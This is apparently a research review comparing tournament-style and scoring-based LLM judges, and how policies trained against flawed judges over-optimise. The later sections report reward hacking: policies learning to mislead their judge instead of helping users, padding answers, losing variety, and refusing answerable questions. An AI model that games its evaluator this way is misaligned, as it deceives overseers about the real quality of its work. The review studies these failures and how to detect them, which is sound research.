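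The paper compares a knockout with ratings based on a round robin, using eight answers to each MATH problem. With the larger judge, the knockout reached 90.0% and the ratings 90.3%. With eight votes per match, the knockout reached 90.4% and the ratings 90.5%. The round robin used four times as many matches but scored at most 0.3 points higher. A specialised mathematics model wrote the answers, so many groups probably contained several correct ones, which makes selection easy for any format.

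### One judge per aspect

Guan and Du improve the verdict in each match by having five judges vote on it. Each judge compares the same two solutions on a different aspect, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or calculation mistakes, and may express no preference. The solution with more votes advances.

One match compared two solutions to a problem about counting the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle under a certain condition. One solution gave 8 because it didn't account for the seven positions where each arrangement can start, and the other gave the correct answer, 56. Four judges preferred the correct solution, and the judge responsible for units abstained.

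For the results in the table, GPT-5.2 wrote eight solutions per problem and GPT-5-mini judged them. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and HLE is a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many fields. The last column shows the quality of the chosen chess moves, measured in pawns by the chess engine Stockfish.

| Selection method | AIME (%) | HMMT (%) | HLE (%) | Legal chess move (%) | Best chess move (pawns) |
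|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 1.87 |
| Conventional scorer | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 1.67 |
| Aspect judges approve or reject each solution | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.86 |
| Knockout, five votes by a general judge | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 1.52 |
| Knockout, votes by aspect judges | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 1.98 |

The aspect judges did better when they compared solutions than when they approved or rejected each one separately. But a knockout with a general judge, asked only which solution was better, did worse on every task than the aspect judges' separate verdicts. Comparing solutions therefore helped only with specific criteria. Across three generators and five tasks, the full method was best in 14 of 15 cases.

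The gain over individual judging may be smaller than it looks. Five yes-or-no votes can produce only six totals, so candidates often tie and the winner is drawn at random. Scores from 0 to 10 would be a stronger baseline. The knockout also uses more compute. Five judges comparing seven pairs in both orders make 70 calls, against 40 for individual judging, and each knockout call contains two solutions, so when solutions are long the judges read about 3.5 times as much text.

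Only the last task is open-ended, since several moves can be good. The gain over separate approvals was 0.13 pawns with GPT-5.2, 0.11 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.54 with the much weaker Qwen3-8B. The Qwen figure is the least certain, because Guan and Du give no confidence interval for it and a forced mate counts as 100 pawns, so one position can shift the average over 300 positions by a third of a pawn. Their intervals for the other two models are too narrow for one such position to explain the gains. Guan and Du didn't test summaries or long-form writing.

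They also compared tournament formats on the two chess tasks.

| Format | Legal move, GPT-5.2 (%) | Legal move, Gemini (%) | Best move, GPT-5.2 (pawns) | Best move, Gemini (pawns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 70.0 | 98.7 | 1.98 | 0.17 |
| Double elimination | 72.3 | 99.0 | 1.91 | 0.19 |
| Swiss | 70.3 | 98.0 | 1.94 | 0.17 |

No format was consistently best. Across five redraws of the knockout bracket, the GPT-5.2 result for legal moves ranged from 68.7% to 71.3%, so luck could explain most of the differences between formats. The round robin's 75.7% on that task is well above this range, but it took four times as many matches as the knockout.

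The generator often limits the result more than the selection does. With sixteen solutions per problem, GPT-5.2 produced no correct one for 57% of the HMMT problems, and the knockout missed an available correct solution for only 1.1%. On HLE, GPT-5.2 produced no correct solution for 72% of questions, and the knockout missed one for another 12.7%, almost half of the questions it could have got right. More candidates would mainly help where none of the solutions is correct, and a better judge where the knockout misses a correct one.

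Aspect judges are useful for open-ended tasks because users can change what counts as better without generating new outputs. Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and gave its vote three times the usual weight. The selected solutions were 8 to 16% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most three problems on either mathematics test.

### When an informed grader beats a tournament

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, October 2025) reports a case in which individual scoring worked best. OpenAI's o3 wrote sixteen proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and human experts graded all 464 from 0 to 7. The researchers then tested ways of picking one proof per problem, all with o3 as the judge.

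ProofGrader scores each proof separately five times and takes the median. The proofs it picked from groups of sixteen had an average expert grade of 4.14, close to the 4.62 that perfect selection would have achieved. Proofs picked by a judge that only labelled them correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. The round robin and the knockout both picked better proofs than average, but ProofGrader's picks had higher grades at every group size.

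ProofGrader takes 80 calls for sixteen proofs, which is fewer than the 120 two-proof comparisons in a round robin but far more than the 15 in a knockout.

ProofGrader's main advantage was having a correct reference solution and a marking scheme that another model had derived from that solution. For one problem about polynomials, the scheme gives two points for a particular counting argument, two for the conclusion that follows from it and two for proving a lemma, and it caps the grade at three if the proof stops after the counting argument. With both documents, a single o3 score differed from the expert grade by an average of 0.96 points. The average difference was 1.07 with only the marking scheme, 1.33 with only the reference solution and 1.68 with neither.

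Without the documents, o3 overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one proof full marks, but with the documents it noticed that a key inequality was false and gave the proof one point. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof looked sophisticated but contained a basic logical error. Showing a judge two proofs at once doesn't solve this problem, since a polished wrong proof can look better than a clumsy one that makes real progress.

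Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong, well-informed scorer matters more than using the same judge in pairwise procedures. They don't specify what information the judge was given for the comparisons. If it had only the problem and the two proofs, the experiment mixes the effect of scoring with the effect of better information. A knockout whose judge also has the marking scheme and votes five times per match would separate these effects.

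The human experts used the same marking schemes as ProofGrader, so it had been given the criteria it was tested against. With newly generated schemes, o3's average error rose to between 1.16 and 1.20, still much lower than without any documents. A good scheme therefore helps, but the benefit is harder to obtain for a research report, which has no official solution to derive a scheme from.

### Rating research hypotheses by debate

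A newly proposed scientific hypothesis has no reference solution to check it against. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses a tournament to decide which hypotheses are worth a scientist's time. A scientist states a research goal, and several agents based on Gemini search the literature, then write, review and rank hypotheses. Other agents combine or refine the top-ranked hypotheses and summarise recurring criticisms for the next round of writing. Each refined hypothesis has to compete against the original instead of replacing it.

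New hypotheses keep arriving, so a fixed bracket would be impractical. The system uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating R_A has an expected score against one with rating R_B of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

and after the match its rating changes by k(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and k sets the largest possible change. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, except that the program updates the ratings after each match instead of fitting all the results together. With k = 32, a hypothesis rated 1,300 gains about 12 points if it beats one rated 1,200 but loses about 20 if it is defeated.

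Every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. The program favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly rated ones. The judge simulates a scientific debate over several turns to pick a winner between top-ranked hypotheses, but compares lower-ranked ones in a single turn. In tests, the debate format ranked strong hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison and reduced the judge's preference for the hypothesis presented second.

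To check whether the ratings track quality, Gottweis and colleagues gave the system difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This evidence is useful, but it covers questions with right answers, not the open research goals the system was built for.

On 203 research goals, the best ratings rose steadily as the system worked. This is weaker evidence because the ratings reflect only the judge's verdicts. The system also uses feedback from earlier debates to write new hypotheses, so their ratings may rise partly because they suit the judge better.

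Experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced them. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than 2.5, the average across all four systems. Its average ratings were 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

Laboratory results are stronger evidence about the whole system. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Of three further candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence for this use, one did. That drug worked on one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the concentration it needed for the non-leukaemia control cells, but two other types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive than the control. In a study of liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at two of the three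 proposed targets had significant effects in lab-grown liver tissue.

These experiments provide little evidence about the ranking itself, because they tested only highly ranked suggestions that experts had then selected. Without tests of lower-ranked suggestions, the tournament's contribution is unknown. A third case is more informative, though it is a single example. The system's top-ranked explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species matched a finding that a research group had made but not yet published.

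A later system, *CytoCoScientist* (2026), also uses Elo ratings but relies on them less. It compares biological hypotheses in pairs on four criteria, including novelty and fit with the research goal, and selects the four with the highest ratings in each round. It then tests their predictions against patient data and separately reports any effects that run in the opposite direction. Testing some low-rated hypotheses as well could show whether the ratings predict which hypotheses hold up.

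## Training against a flawed judge

Training reinforces whatever the judge prefers, even when the judge is wrong, so over many updates the policy can learn to routinely produce outputs that exploit a rare mistake. In over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of this, because the test outputs were not optimised against that judge.

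The effect is easy to measure on mathematics problems because the policy can learn from a judge that never sees the correct answers while a program uses them to track real accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy this way with three judges from the same model family. Each judge read one solution at a time, and the reward rose with the judge's confidence that the answer was right.

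| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start (%) | Accepted in steps 101–150 (%) | Policy's accuracy at the start (%) | Accuracy after 150 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45 | 99 | 33 | 9 |
| 3 billion | 27 | 86 | 33 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 16 | 47 | 33 | 33 |

Larger judges accepted fewer of the policy's wrong answers, but even the largest came to accept almost half of them. Such answers can be very plausible. In one answer from a bigger policy, which the largest judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

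The flat accuracy in the last row may not be due to the judge, since this small policy didn't clearly improve even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters did clearly improve with those rewards, by 5.4 points, but its accuracy was 61% both before and after training with the largest judge.

### Whether comparisons limit the damage

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates change the goal of training from maximising a score to fitting preferences. Conventional scores often have no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising its score by exaggerating one feature, whereas a win rate can't exceed 1. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), whose method compares each output with a reference answer, also argues that its pairwise objective lowers the risk of reward hacking. Pref-GRPO and the comparison-trained policy of Jia and colleagues showed less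 reward hacking, but both experiments also changed the judge.

The policy can also keep exaggerating a trait the judge favours, even though the reward is capped. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two similar reports. A report of 1,100 words then beats one of 1,000, and once the whole group has reached 1,100, a report of 1,200 beats the rest. Because the opponents change with the policy, a slightly longer report always has an advantage. A scorer with a maximum mark can stop rewarding extra length, since outputs that all get that mark tie.

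A small bias also decides more matches as outputs become closer in quality. Suppose the judge's impression of a draft is its quality plus a bonus for length, and the two are independent and normally distributed. If the standard deviation of quality is twice that of the bonus, the longer draft wins 65% of matches. If it later falls to a fifth of the bonus's, the longer draft wins 94%, although the judge's bias hasn't changed.

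Individual scores with the same bias would have the same problem, so it matters whether comparing answers strengthens the bias. The experiments by Tripathi and colleagues suggest that it can. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found that judges favoured long and authoritative answers more when they compared two answers than when they rated each alone. In their remedy, the judge still compares the answers but first reasons about each one separately. This reduced the bias and beat individual ratings on a standard benchmark.

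Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether comparisons slow reward hacking. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the pairwise version, it read two solutions and picked the better one, which got a reward of 1 while the other got 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to mislead, but the trained model learned to exploit the pairwise judge faster than the baseline judge, even with the same number of judgements.

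Part of the reason may be that the two judges had different tasks. When both solutions are wrong, a judge that checks answers can reject both, but a judge that picks the better one has to reward a wrong answer. The experiment was also preliminary and had no separate test problems, but it is still evidence against the idea that comparing solutions is in itself a defence against a flawed judge.

An opponent that criticised solutions worked better than one that competed. When Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to write critiques of its own solutions for the judge to read, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, while the baseline's declined as its reward rose. The critiques needed a word limit because otherwise the critic won almost every time by writing more.

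### Judges that reason before deciding

A more capable judge might leave the policy less to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale published in March 2026, tested this with a stronger model, the open gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. It scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its judgements. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers used these smaller judges to train three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the reference judge grade the results.

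All the policies trained with judges that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the top score from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the initial model didn't prevent it either, nor did rubrics written by the reference judge.

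The reference judge's scores for the policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly at first, then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read roughly 100 outputs from the Llama policy, they found it had learned a consistent way to mislead the judge instead of helping the user. Changing the reference judge's instructions to target this pattern didn't solve the problem.

It is therefore hard to tell which policies gained real quality. The Llama policy's late gains clearly weren't real. The early gains, before the fall in one case and the sharp rise in the other, may well be partly real, but the study has no human ratings to confirm them.

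Its outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing each answer with a baseline model's. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the training with judges that compared answers in a round robin. The judge that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking, and the one that did led to outputs that other judges overrated.

| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
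|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, reasoning judge that scores (4 billion parameters) | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama policy, reasoning judge that compares (8 billion parameters) | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched o3 on this benchmark but was far less useful. The policy trained on comparisons did much better on hard prompts than the one trained on scores, but its judge was also twice as large, so the comparisons may not be the cause of the improvement.

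A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set poorly predicted training results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect), yet only the policies trained with the reasoning judge kept improving by the reference judge's scores. Policies trained with reasoning judges that hadn't learned to imitate the reference judge got high scores only from the judges that trained them. Imitation may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses as well as its skill, which would let a policy learn to exploit the reference judge without training against it.

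Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes policies that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge was biased against that kind of answer. A jury still had the biases its members shared. Five copies of one model with different instructions, like the aspect judges Guan and Du used for selection, are especially likely to share biases.

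### Length

Length inflation is the easiest form of over-optimisation to see. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on ordinary chat requests. The model's average answer on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

No judge compared the policy's outputs in this experiment. A conventional scorer rated each answer, and the reward was

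R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

where the reference score is the same scorer's rating of a fixed reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the estimated probability that the answer beats the reference. The reward therefore had a maximum of 1, like a win rate, and the answers still doubled in length.

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose multiplies the reward by

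1 / (1 + 0.33 · ℓ / mean ℓ)

where ℓ is the answer's length and the mean is over its group. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. With this change, the average answer was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score was 92.8, so the extra length in the first run had bought nothing.

The policy in *Nemotron 3 Nano* also grew more verbose, but mostly in its private reasoning, which the judge doesn't see. NVIDIA therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking. The policy used more computation to get better rewards, on prompts that usually don't need much reasoning. To limit it, NVIDIA adds a group-relative length bonus to the reward from the ring of comparisons. For the reasoning part of response i, with length ℓᵢ, the calculation is

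wᵢ = 1 − (ℓᵢ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

bonusᵢ = 0.5 · (wᵢ − mean w)

so the shortest reasoning in the group has w = 1 and the longest has w = 0. For example, four responses with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning have bonuses of about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. The final answer gets a bonus in the same way. A hard prompt that needs long reasoning carries no penalty as a whole, because only differences within the group count.

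The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each get another 0.5, but only if their reward from the comparisons is in the top fifth of the group. This keeps the extra bonus from going to short, poor responses. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses the same bonuses with a full round robin.

The basic bonus has no such condition, and its size doesn't depend on how much the lengths differ. If the shortest reasoning is 1,000 tokens and the longest 1,010, their bonuses are still 0.5 apart. Li and colleagues object to added bonuses more generally, because a policy can collect them without doing the task well. In their tests, every penalty they added quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward. NVIDIA's result shows this isn't inevitable, perhaps because its bonus is small compared with a helpfulness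 score from 1 to 5. The same bonus would have much more influence if it were added to win rates, which only run from 0 to 1.

### Diversity

A policy can also exploit a judge by giving the same kind of answer every time. A single match doesn't reveal this, since each answer may be good on its own. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in role-playing, where a character that always replies the same way soon becomes dull.

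Their method splits each group into random pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, neither response counts in the update. Losers get a fixed penalty. The shortest winner in the group gets a fixed reward, and the reward for other winners is inversely proportional to their length, so a winner twice as long gets half as much.

The method then adds a diversity bonus. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method measures how far each response lies from the average of a small subgroup. The bonus ranges from 0 for the most typical response to 1 for the most unusual, multiplied by a chosen weight. If all the responses are nearly alike, none gets a bonus, which avoids rewarding trivial differences.

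To measure variety, Cao and colleagues counted how many clusters of similar meaning the responses formed. PPO and GRPO used individual scores.

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | Comparisons with diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

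The method produced about 30% more clusters than GRPO on average, but every trained model was less varied than the untrained one. The improvement over GRPO came from the diversity bonus rather than the comparisons. Without the bonus, the largest model's responses formed 1.84 clusters, slightly fewer than with GRPO on individual scores.

The diversity bonus lowered the rating for basic answer quality from 2.81 to 2.60 and left the rating for staying in character almost unchanged at about 5. When the researchers kept the bonus but replaced the comparisons with individual scores, the number of clusters rose to 7.67 and the rating for staying in character fell to 4.22. A policy can exploit a diversity bonus too, because a response can be unusual simply by being out of character.

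Image generators lose variety in the same way. *DiverseGRPO* groups the images made for one caption by their content and bases a bonus on each group's size, to encourage the generator to produce new kinds of image.

### Checks that can reveal the problem

A round robin's average reward is always one half, so developers need another measure to detect over-optimisation. The training judge's own scores are a poor choice because it overrates outputs that exploit it.

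The evaluation judge should therefore be a model that had no part in training, like the second judge that graded the Tournament-GRPO policies. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a large model only for evaluation and shows it responses to the same prompt from before and after reinforcement learning. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) rewards the policy with GPT-5-mini's verdicts but uses the larger GPT-5 for most of its other measurements. Two people also labelled 120 examples each to check the judges that detect hacking. A judge from another company would be a stricter test than a larger model from the same family, but it can also fail, as GPT-4.1's verdicts on the Llama policy show.

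People can catch what both judges miss. In a blind comparison, they choose between outputs from before and after training, shown in random order. About 400 independent comparisons give a win rate with a standard error of 2.5 points, enough to detect a large change but not a small one. Reading outputs without comparing them takes less work and can reveal more. If a policy uses some trick in 10% of its outputs, a reader of 30 random outputs has a 96% chance of seeing it. People also tend to accept mistakes that are confident and well written, so factual claims need checking against sources.

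Matches against earlier versions of the policy can show when real progress stopped. If the training judge prefers the latest version to one saved 200 steps earlier, but an independent judge or human readers don't, the policy is probably learning to please the training judge. The training judge's verdict alone isn't enough, because a policy that gets better at exploiting that judge will also beat its earlier versions. Using several old versions helps detect cycles, in which the latest policy beats the previous one but loses to a much older one. Kenton and colleagues ran such matches between solution writers and critics from different stages of training. Both improved early on, and the results levelled off at around 40% of the training steps, about when accuracy on the test problems did. The matches showed no clear cycles.
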